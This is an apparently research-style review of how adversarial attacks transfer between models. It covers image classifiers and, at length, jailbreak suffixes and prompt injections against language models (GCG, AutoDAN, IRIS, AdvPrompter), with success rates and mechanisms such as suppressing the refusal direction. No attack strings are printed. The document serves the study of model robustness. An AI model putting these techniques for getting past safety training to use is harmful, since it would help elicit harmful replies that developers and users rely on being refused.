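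Any constraint on noise might also help it transfer, by stopping it from exploiting so many quirks. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) tested a constraint unrelated to naturalness. They took noise attacks that had already transferred between pairs of older convolutional networks and rebuilt them with noise in only 17% to 45% of the pixels. On average, 76% still transferred. Because all the original attacks had transferred, the rate could only fall, but the result suggests that an attacker can leave most of the image unchanged without losing most of the transfer. It provides no evidence that a constraint by itself improves transfer.

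### Photographs that nobody altered

The extreme case of a natural-looking attack is a real photograph that a classifier gets wrong. It has no optimised perturbation to detect or remove. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 such photographs, called ImageNet-A, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They gathered many candidates from the internet and kept ones that ResNet-50 models misclassified.

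Those photographs transferred very well to other networks of the time. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, classified only about 2% of them correctly. Collins and colleagues, following Hendrycks and colleagues, attribute this to shared shortcuts. Networks trained on similar photographs learn the same misleading associations, such as the one between sharks and water, and then fail on the same exceptions.

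The selection matters when interpreting that 2%. The researchers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so its failure rate on the set doesn't measure how often it misreads photographs in general. Choosing failures from a large pool is also a crude way to search for inputs that fool a source model, and it could have picked out errors specific to that model. DenseNet-121's high failure rate shows that most of the errors were shared. This is about the best evidence available that natural inputs transfer well between models of the same generation.

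ImageNet-A is poor evidence that natural adversarial images keep transferring to newer models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on captioned pictures from the internet, classified about 77% of ImageNet-A correctly. Google's CoCa classified about 90% correctly in 2022. Both were much larger than ResNet-50 and had learned from far more varied pictures, which should make them less reliant on shortcuts. Stutz and colleagues' result also suggests that transfer will decline, since attacks that consist of ordinary mistakes should weaken as models make fewer of them.

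An attacker can look for mistakes that newer models still make, or rerun a diffusion attack with a better source. But the photographs from 2019 are a fixed set, and a saved collection of natural failures probably won't work well on next year's classifier.

### Source models that are slightly robust

Another way to make an attack recognisable is to keep the norm bound but use an adversarially trained source model. During adversarial training, patterns that a tiny change can flip stop being useful to the network, so it has to rely more on patterns that survive, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of fur. People also use many of these patterns.

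Suppose an attacker wants such a network to label a dog as a cat. Faint static no longer works well, because training has made the network less sensitive to much of it. The gradient points instead towards cat-like changes that still affect the network's output, and the perturbation begins to show outlines or textures that a person might recognise. The attack still counts as unconstrained, because this readability is a by-product of the source model's training and the attacker didn't require it.

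Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested whether these perturbations transfer better. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random wrong class as its target, and attacked versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. Every attack could change any pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, and all used the same transfer aids. The robustness parameter $\varepsilon$ is the Euclidean size of the changes that the source network had learned to resist, so $\varepsilon = 0$ is an ordinary network. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent, and all use one of the three objectives they tried. That objective was the most effective at $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ another did 3 to 7 points better on the three convolutional targets shown here.

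| Target network | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 v2 (convolutional) | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer, trained on captions) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

These are large gains for a hard task. With 1,000 classes, a random guess would match the target class 0.1% of the time, so an ordinary source network gave almost no control over CLIP, while a moderately robust one gave control in about a quarter of cases. The ordinary source already used momentum and random resizing, so the baseline wasn't neglected this time. The researchers did not test ensembles, because training and attacking many robust networks would have taken too much computation.

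Comparing ViT and CLIP helps separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training. Both are transformers, but ViT was trained on ImageNet's labels, as the source model was, while CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attack reached 33.4% on ViT and 11.2% on CLIP. Transfer therefore fell considerably when the target was a transformer instead of a convolutional network, and fell considerably further when the transformer's training was also different. With only one pair of models, we can't tell how much of that second drop came from the pictures and how much from the captions.

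The best amount of source robustness depended on the target. With the objective in the table, success against convolutional targets peaked at about $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and then fell, while success against transformers peaked at a higher $\varepsilon$. Ordinary source networks had almost no success against adversarially trained targets, but success rose as the source became more robust.

Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to features that networks share. An ordinary source network uses many fragile features that other networks lack. A slightly robust one doesn't use the most fragile features but still uses those that most networks have in common. A very robust one doesn't use even the moderately fragile features that ordinary targets depend on, so an attack built on it doesn't alter them.

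To check this, they altered photographs until the source network represented each one the same way as a very different target photograph. Then they measured how similar the altered and target photographs' representations were in another network, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For VGG16, the similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source network, rose to 0.53 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and fell back to 0.33 by $\varepsilon = 5$. The attacks' success rose and fell in much the same way.

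That curve is hard to reconcile with the idea that interpretability makes attacks transfer. Perturbations should keep getting easier to recognise as the source network becomes more robust, yet transfer to ordinary networks peaks at a fairly low level of robustness and then gets worse. A better summary is that an attack transfers when it uses the same patterns as the target, including non-robust features that people don't notice as well as patterns they can see.

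Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), described the peak as a trade-off between two properties of the source network. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more smoothly as the input changes, which helps attacks transfer, but it also makes the network's gradients less like those of an ordinary target. Their account doesn't depend on readability either. There's no single best level of robustness, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture has to compromise.

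### Whether such images sway people

If transferable attacks use patterns that people also use, some of them should affect people. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They optimised norm-bounded noise on an ensemble of image classifiers, added a stage that imitates the blurring of peripheral vision, and showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second. When choosing between two classes, viewers made more mistakes than when the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it, so the pattern of the noise mattered, not just its amount.

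With such a short exposure, people may simply not have had time to look properly. Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed nothing like a cat. People picked the version that the noise had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance.

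These biases in forced choices are small, whereas the same kind of noise makes classifiers fail almost completely. A person looking at one of the pictures normally still sees what it shows. The experiments are evidence against a sharp division between noise that only machines respond to and content that people can read, because attacks built to work on many classifiers had some influence on people too. But the researchers produced that effect by optimising noise over several models, without requiring the result to look like anything.

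## How reliably do unreadable text attacks transfer between language models?

Unreadable text attacks don't transfer very reliably. A gibberish suffix built on one open model often works on models with light safety training but seldom on those with more thorough training. A small minority of suffixes transfer far better than the rest, so a published transfer rate depends heavily on whether it describes a typical suffix or the best one the researchers found.

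### The 2023 claim

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes transfer to commercial chatbots. They fitted two suffixes, from different random starts, to the same 25 harmful requests on two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna at once. They fitted a third suffix on both Vicuna models and two sizes of another open chatbot, Guanaco. Then they tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table shows success rates in per cent.

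| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined end to end | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Whichever of these four works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

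Adding the Guanacos as source models raised the success rate substantially on Claude 1 and moderately on GPT-3.5, but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes raised the rate to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

Unlike the other rows, the last row counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked, which gives the attacker four tries. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight replies per try, allowing up to 32 chances per request. The best single suffix on GPT-4 reached 34.5%, and GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests with no attack.

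GPT-3.5 may also have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, and Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers transfer much better when one model has learned from another's outputs. Claude 2 had no such link to the source models, and the attack hardly worked on it. (They also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests.)

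The search also showed signs of overfitting. As the researchers fitted a suffix to the four source models, its success on commercial models rose for about the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, while its score on the source models levelled off.

One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 even with the suffixes, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each one in plain English, and got nearly all of them answered.

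### A wider range of targets

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They built three suffixes on each of three sets of source models from the 2023 work (one Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos). To measure a suffix's effect, they subtracted the success rate without it from the rate with it and counted negative results as zero. They tested each suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to build it, so unfamiliar requests can't explain a failure on a new model.

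Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation for safety, which trains a model using comparisons between better and worse replies. Average transfer to all six was close to zero from every set of source models. Suffixes transferred to some of the other seven, including MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but inconsistently.

Building the suffixes on preference-trained models didn't help them transfer. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But the suffixes built on the larger version raised the attack success rate on that same model by only 4 points on average, so their failure to transfer is poor evidence about how a stronger attack would transfer.

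Meade and colleagues also reran part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings. They got similar transfer rates on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT. They found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the 2023 paper gives no rate. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4. The 2023 numbers therefore seem right for the kind of model most of them came from.

Overfitting might have hurt transfer in the main experiment, where the searches averaged about 1,730 steps, more than three times as many as in 2023. But the rerun stopped at 500 steps, and its attacks still failed on Llama 2.

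Models aligned only by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, were far more vulnerable. After 100 steps of direct attack, suffixes had raised the attack success rate by 40 points or more on most of the fine-tuned models tested, but had not raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling. The researchers made one of the fine-tuned models by training the base version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. It refused ordinary harmful requests almost as often as the preference-trained models did but was much easier to attack, so a model can apparently learn another model's refusals without learning its resistance to unreadable suffixes.

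The one controlled comparison doesn't show that preference optimisation causes that resistance. Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with each method, and the two versions were about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small. Another possibility is that developers who use preference optimisation also do more safety work of other kinds. For example, several of the resistant models had been through extensive human red-teaming.

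Two methods that produce more fluent text did no better. BEAST builds an attack one token at a time from the source model's high-probability continuations. AutoDAN-Liu, a 2023 method by Xiaogeng Liu and others that is distinct from Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, repeatedly alters whole sentences and paragraphs and keeps the most effective versions. With Vicuna as the source, both transferred inconsistently and did especially badly on the six preference-trained models. This counts against the idea that fluency alone makes an attack transfer, but Vicuna refuses so weakly that an attack can succeed on it without being strong enough to work on a better-defended model.

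Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a similar pattern in newer models with a different attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. They put GCG tokens before and after a readable instruction, fitted them to the small open model Qwen3-4B, and kept only cases that had worked on that model at least once.

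| GCG tokens fitted to | Qwen3-4B (source) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 61.3 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 1.9 | under 2 |
| Many tasks | 47.5 | 36.0 | 29.6 | 7.7 | under 2 |

Unlike the Llama 2 suffixes, these tokens kept much of their strength on other models in the same family. Fitting them to many tasks made them weaker on the source model but stronger on larger Qwen models and on Gemini, so an attacker can reduce overfitting without making the tokens readable.

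The low success rates on GPT-5 are only modest evidence that gibberish attacks transfer poorly, because GPT-5 was also hard to attack with readable text. Hofer and colleagues refined an attack in fluent English directly on GPT-5, and it succeeded less than 5% of the time. GCG was also weak in this setting, and choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient.

### Picking the best of many suffixes

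Suffixes vary widely in effectiveness, which average success rates don't show. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, built a separate suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, using one source model at a time, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were both universal and transferable, but those few were very effective.

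On Llama 2, with no transfer between models, suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the requests researchers had built them for, while the single best suffix succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests. If GCG had found the strongest suffix for each request, no suffix built for a different request could have done better. Its searches evidently stop well short of the best attack, and choosing the best suffix afterwards makes up for some of that shortfall.

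Selection mattered even more for transfer. The best rate on one version of the open model Mistral rose from 22% to 82%, and on Vicuna from 50% to 94%, while transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed fairly low. These figures overstate how well the attacks transfer, because the researchers chose the best attack for each pair of source and target models and scored it on the same requests they had used to choose it. An attacker copying this procedure would have to send the target 2,500 queries.

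Chance accounts for part of the variation. When Huang and colleagues reran GCG from ten random starts, the resulting suffixes varied widely in strength. Some requests also yielded stronger suffixes more often than chance would explain.

This helps reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic results. Suppose one suffix in ten transfers well and each is an independent draw. A batch of three then has a 27% chance of including a good one, and a batch of 50 has a 99% chance. Researchers who average results over three suffixes will mostly measure ones that don't transfer well, while an attacker who can test 50 needs only one to work.

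However, choosing among suffixes doesn't help if none of them transfer to the target model. With Llama 3 as the source model and all 50 plain GCG suffixes tried on every request, GPT-3.5 answered 70% of requests, but GPT-4o answered only 2%.

### The refusal direction

The suffixes that travel seem to interfere with refusal itself. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024 Arditi and others compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages:

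$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result, $v$, is the refusal direction. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful requests less often.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how far a suffix moves a request away from this direction. If $a$ is the activation for the request alone and $a'$ the activation with the suffix added, the push is

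$$\Delta = \langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets measure how far an activation points along $v$. The researchers built 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested whether each suffix also worked on the other requests. On every model, a larger push went with more success. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2.

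Most of that evidence concerns universality, because it comes from trying suffixes on new requests to the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models. When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, a larger push was again associated with more success. Suffixes transferred from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 worked too rarely for any effect to be detectable.

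The same study reports that semantic similarity between two requests only weakly predicts whether a suffix built for one will work on the other. All the suffixes came from GCG, so the study doesn't test whether a readable suffix would transfer better.

Push correlates with success, but that doesn't prove it causes success. Ball and colleagues tried rewarding push during GCG's search on Llama 3.2. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, then fell when they increased the reward further. *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues, 2025) found that on Llama 2, GCG already moves activations steadily away from refusal, in a direction that changes little between steps 100 and 500.

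Huang and colleagues provide a much stronger test with IRIS, a method that penalises a suffix if the source model's activations still point along the refusal direction. IRIS also replaces GCG's scripted target reply with one that the source model gives when the researchers suppress refusal. With Llama 3 as the source, adding IRIS to GCG raised the success rate from 2% to 58% on Llama 3 itself, from 12% to 82% on Vicuna, and from 8% to 90% on a version of Mistral, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama 2. IRIS does not require suffixes to be readable, so a better objective can greatly improve the transfer of unreadable attacks.

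They also added IRIS to AutoDAN-Liu, which allows a rough comparison between gibberish and fluent attacks that share a source model and refusal penalty. Each figure is the percentage of 50 new requests on which the single best suffix from Llama 3 succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
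| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 | not given | not given |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 | 34 | 70 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 | 74 | 90 |
| AutoDAN-Liu with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 | 46 | 56 |

With IRIS, the fluent attack did better on all four GPT models, by a wide margin on the two newer ones. The gibberish attack did better on both models with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful replies. One of these was a retrained version of the source model, which might have favoured an attack fitted closely to the source. But the gibberish attack also did better on the other, Mistral, which comes from a different developer.

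Unlike GCG, AutoDAN-Liu starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote. Some of its lead on the GPT models may therefore come from that person's knowledge of how to get around refusals, rather than from the fluency of its prompts.

### Constraints on the reply

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, attribute poor transfer to "superfluous constraints" on the model's reply. A readability constraint is different because it applies to the attacker's text.

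GCG scores a suffix by the probability of one scripted opening to the reply, $a_1, \ldots, a_k$:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(a_i \mid \text{input}, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}).$$

The scripted opening may not match how the model would naturally begin a harmful reply, in which case the search misses suffixes that would have worked. Yang and colleagues call this the response pattern constraint. The other problem is the token tail constraint, which penalises small differences late in the opening, such as a line break or bold type. Models format their replies differently, so this constraint can tie an attack more closely to its source model. Tightening the search in these ways probably increased overfitting rather than reducing it.

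Their fix is to add a plain-English instruction about how to begin the reply and to score only the first tokens of that opening. With Llama 3 as the source, this raised average success on seven targets from 18.4% to 50.3%, though the gain varied widely between targets. Success on the source rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, so retention (average target success divided by source success) hardly changed, going from 58% to 59%. With Llama 2 as the source, retention did improve, from 40% to 64%.

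The gains in percentage points were largest on weakly defended targets. For attacks transferred from Llama 3, the success rate rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna and from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4.

Most of the fix's improvement came from its readable English instruction. Yang and colleagues averaged a 44.8% success rate on the targets with the instruction and the old scoring. With the new scoring but no instruction, they averaged 14.1%, slightly below ordinary GCG. Their main comparison doesn't include the instruction without gibberish, so it doesn't show how much the gibberish contributes. Zou and colleagues tried a similar instruction alone in 2023, and it succeeded 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4. The requests, judges and model versions were different, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the gibberish mattered a lot on GPT-3.5 and perhaps very little on GPT-4.

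### Prompts that models understand and people don't

Gibberish can transfer only if different models respond to it in similar ways. *RLPrompt* (2022) provided early evidence that they do, using harmless tasks such as changing the sentiment of a sentence. Many of its machine-made prompts looked like nonsense, yet they worked on models other than the one that produced them.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested this more directly. They took 100 ordinary prompts, collected 100 replies to each from Vicuna, and asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the replies. Then they used GCG to alter GPT-4's guess until the collected replies became as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the difference between the replies to the original prompt $p^*$ and those to the new prompt $p$:

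$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\right].$$

The difference between two prompts is zero if they produce the same replies with the same probabilities. The finished prompts looked garbled, but 92% of them were closer to the original by this measure than GPT-4's readable guess.

These "evil twins" transferred well. GPT-4 rated whether each reply answered the original prompt, and 71% of replies from Vicuna itself got the top mark. The figure was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4, 54% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku. Most retention rates were therefore far higher than for GCG jailbreaks on well-defended models, probably partly because ordinary prompts don't have to overcome a refusal. Models may interpret garbled text similarly but differ in how firmly they refuse.

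Evil twins aren't completely unreadable, however. The search for one starts from a readable guess, and some of the guess's words survive. For example, the garbled version of a prompt about aerating soil still contains "aerate soil". Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time to check whether the odd ones mattered, and found that this usually disrupted an evil twin more than an ordinary prompt. But they ran that test on the models used to build the prompts, and another model might respond mostly to the surviving English.

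The researchers added a penalty for improbable text to make the prompts more fluent. On the source model, this left the result further from the original prompt in 70% of cases. They didn't test whether the more fluent versions transferred better.

Findings also differ on whether such prompts transfer better from small models to large ones or the reverse. In *RLPrompt*, prompts from small models worked as well or better on large ones, while prompts from large models did much worse on small ones. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite among Pythia models. The results may differ because *RLPrompt* measured task performance, where larger models have a natural advantage, while Melamed and colleagues measured how closely the replies matched those to the original prompt.

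The measured transfer rate depends on how strictly a study defines success, just as it does for jailbreaks. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reports a test on GPT-3 of 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic text. Of these prompts, 50% produced the same first token as on GPT-2, 21% produced something toxic, and 4% produced exactly the same toxic output.

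The machine-made prompts that transfer best may also be the ones that look most like language. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Rakotonirina and others, which found that the prompts that transferred best contained a larger share of English words. Zou and colleagues noticed a similar pattern, though they didn't measure it: their suffixes tended to have more recognisable structure when fitted to several requests and models at once. They hadn't asked for readable text, so the structure was probably a by-product of searching for suffixes that work on many models.

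## Do fluent machine-written prompts transfer better than unreadable ones?

Fluent machine-written prompts often transfer better than unreadable ones, but not reliably. In one comparison, fluent prompts built on a small open model worked on GPT-3.5 about four times as often as gibberish built on that same small model. But gibberish built on four models together beat a fluent method on GPT-4o, and several fluent methods fail on the same heavily safety-trained models where gibberish fails. The methods also differ in more than fluency, since the fluent ones often search differently and produce longer prompts, and one starts from jailbreaks that people wrote.

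### How a search produces fluent text

In AutoDAN, Zhu and colleagues added a fluency score to GCG's objective. For a candidate token $x$, the total is

$$\text{score}(x) = w \log p(\text{opening} \mid \text{text so far}, x) + \log p(x \mid \text{text so far}).$$

Here "opening" is the scripted start of a compliant reply, "text so far" is the request plus what the search has already written, and $w$ is the weight given to the attack relative to fluency. Suppose token B makes the opening twice as likely as token A does, but is a hundred times less likely to follow the text so far. B scores higher than A only if $2^w$ exceeds 100, meaning $w$ is above about 6.6.

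GCG swaps tokens anywhere in its suffix, whereas AutoDAN writes from left to right and fixes each token before moving on, because changing an early word can ruin the sense of everything after it. The balance between AutoDAN's fluency and attack scores also shifts with the grammar. Nearly every fluent continuation of "in front" is "of", so the fluency score determines the next token, but thousands of words could follow "the", which lets the attack score determine which of them is used.

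AutoDAN-Zhu here refers to Zhu and colleagues' method, to distinguish it from AutoDAN-Liu, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak. AutoDAN-Zhu starts from scratch, but its prompts ended up using tactics familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, such as fictional settings and elaborate formatting instructions.

*AdvPrompter* (2024) describes training a language model to write the suffixes. A search finds suffixes that work on the source model and are likely under the writer model. The writer model is then trained to produce them, and the cycle repeats. After training, it can write a suffix for a new request without another search. Its suffixes for Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12, compared with more than 91,000 for GCG's.

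### Transfer rates side by side

Zhu and colleagues built their attacks on Vicuna-7B and tried them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three other studies also tested both readable and unreadable prompts on OpenAI's models. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He et al., 2024) compared GCG with AutoDAN-Liu, using Llama-2-7B as the source model. *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) used a language model to turn garbled prompts into readable ones. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao et al., 2024) trained a language model to write gibberish suffixes and compared it with AdvPrompter.

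The table gives success rates in per cent, with retention in brackets where there is a source rate to divide by.

| Study | Source | Attack | Fluent? | Source rate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GCG | No | 96.4 | 16.7 (17%) | 0 (0%) | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GCG with a mild fluency penalty | No | 86.9 | 12.2 (14%) | 5.0 (6%) | – |
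| Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN-Zhu | Yes | 88.0 | 66.1 (75%) | 29.4 (33%) | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | GCG | No | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0 (0%) | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN-Liu | Yes | 11 | 7 (64%) | 1 (9%) | – |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Improved GCG | No | – | 91.5 | 30.0 | 40.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Translated gibberish | Yes | – | 96.0 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
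| Kumar and colleagues | Four open models | AmpleGCG-Plus | No | – | 96 | 12 | 18 |
| Kumar and colleagues | One open model | AdvPrompter | Yes | – | – | – | 4 |

Only rows from the same study are comparable. Li and colleagues allowed ten tries per request. Kumar and colleagues allowed 200, which is probably a large part of why their gibberish did so well on GPT-3.5. The studies also used different judges and different versions of the target models.

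### One source model

Zhu and colleagues' result is the table's strongest evidence that fluency improves transfer. The rates on the source model, Vicuna, come from 25 requests that the search hadn't used. AutoDAN-Zhu scored 8 points lower than GCG on Vicuna but 49 points higher on GPT-3.5 and 29 points higher on GPT-4. Its higher retention therefore reflects better transfer, not just a lower score on the source model.

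Adding a mild fluency penalty to GCG barely helped. Attack success fell by about 10 points on Vicuna and 4 or 5 points on GPT-3.5, and rose from 0% to 5% on GPT-4. The penalty cut perplexity from about 288,000 to 1,143, but the text was still far less fluent than real users' prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts averaged 12, making them more predictable than most real prompts. No attack had a perplexity between 12 and 1,143, so the experiment can't show whether transfer improves gradually as text becomes more fluent or only once the text makes sense.

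The comparison also doesn't show that fluency caused the whole gain, because AutoDAN-Zhu searches from left to right and can write more than 200 tokens, while GCG used 20.

The judge may also have inflated the gap, because it counted a reply as a success unless it began with a stock refusal. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand and found that this rule overstated success on GPT-3.5 by about 15%. That error is too small to explain a fourfold difference unless it fell mostly on one method, which is possible. *COLD-Attack* (2024), which compares three fluent methods, notes that both attacks called AutoDAN often produce off-topic replies that a search for refusal phrases would count as successes.

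Using a single source model probably matters more. Zhu and colleagues did this deliberately, and they claim better transfer only when there is one source model or little training data. In Zou and colleagues' 2023 work, the better gibberish suffixes built on two or four models succeeded on between a third and a half of requests on GPT-3.5 and about a third on GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the requests and model versions were different, but it suggests that an attacker could close much of the gap by adding source models instead of requiring fluency.

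### New requests on the same model

Fluency seems to reduce overfitting to requests as well as to models. Zhu and colleagues fitted prompts to a single request on Vicuna and tried them on 25 other requests. All three methods always succeeded on the original request, but on the new ones AutoDAN-Zhu succeeded 77.6% of the time, GCG 44.0% and GCG with the fluency penalty 34.4%.

The pattern was less clear on other models. On Guanaco, AutoDAN-Zhu scored higher than GCG (69.3% to 57.6%), but GCG with the fluency penalty reached 70.4%. On Pythia, plain GCG scored higher (88.7% to 82.0%), but that result means little because Pythia answered 84% of the requests without any attack.

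GCG's disadvantage on Vicuna disappeared when the researchers fitted each prompt to 25 requests instead of one. Training on more requests therefore made up for the lack of a fluency constraint, and training on more source models might do the same.

*AdvPrompter* includes a larger test of GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu on six open models. With a separate prompt fitted to each request, GCG succeeded 86.4% of the time on average and AutoDAN-Zhu 80.9%. GCG did at least as well on every model, which is expected because it can choose from a larger set of texts.

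The order reversed when one prompt per method was fitted to 312 requests and tried once on each of 104 new ones. GCG averaged 44.8% and AutoDAN-Zhu 49.4%. Nearly all of that lead came from Vicuna-7B. On the other five models, the two averages were within half a point of each other. The safest reading is that fluent prompts are somewhat weaker on the requests used in the search, but little or no weaker on new ones.

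The same test gives reason for caution about retention, because GCG succeeded on only 36.7% of new requests on Vicuna-7B, whereas Zhu and colleagues had measured 96.4%. Both groups used the same version of Vicuna, drew requests from the same collection and judged success by looking for refusal phrases. If the lower figure were correct, GCG's retention on GPT-3.5 would be about 46% instead of 17%. AutoDAN-Zhu would still have the higher success rate on the target, which matters more than retention.

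### A fluent attack that failed on its source

Lin and colleagues' results look like a direct contradiction of Zhu and colleagues'. They tried 100 prompts from each method on six targets:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B (source) | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 40 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 11 | 1 | 0 | 35 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

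GCG did much better on GPT-3.5, and AutoDAN-Liu did much better on Vicuna. Their average success rates across the six targets were almost the same, at 7.2% for GCG and 7.5% for AutoDAN-Liu. Retention, which is that average divided by the success rate on the source, was 18% for GCG and 68% for AutoDAN-Liu. AutoDAN-Liu looks more transferable by this measure mainly because it succeeded less often on the source.

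The fluent method in this comparison was AutoDAN-Liu, so the result isn't direct evidence about AutoDAN-Zhu. It is also a poor test of transfer, because 89 of the 100 prompts had failed on Llama 2, the source model. Lin and colleagues transferred all 100, so at least 24 of the 35 successes on Vicuna must have come from prompts that failed on Llama 2. AutoDAN-Liu succeeded more than 99% of the time when run directly on Vicuna, so those prompts may have worked because Vicuna is easy to attack.

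Two features of the search could have limited transfer for both methods. The search fitted each prompt to one request, which leaves more room for overfitting than fitting one prompt to 25 requests. It also stopped as soon as a prompt worked on Llama 2, so many prompts may have been barely strong enough for that model.

AutoDAN-Liu's success rate on GPT-3.5 was 7% in Lin and colleagues' test but 72% in Huang and colleagues' test, which used Llama 3 as the source and reported the best single prompt. With that much variation between studies, Lin and colleagues' results of 7% on GPT-3.5 and 35% on Vicuna are both weak evidence about whether fluent prompts transfer well.

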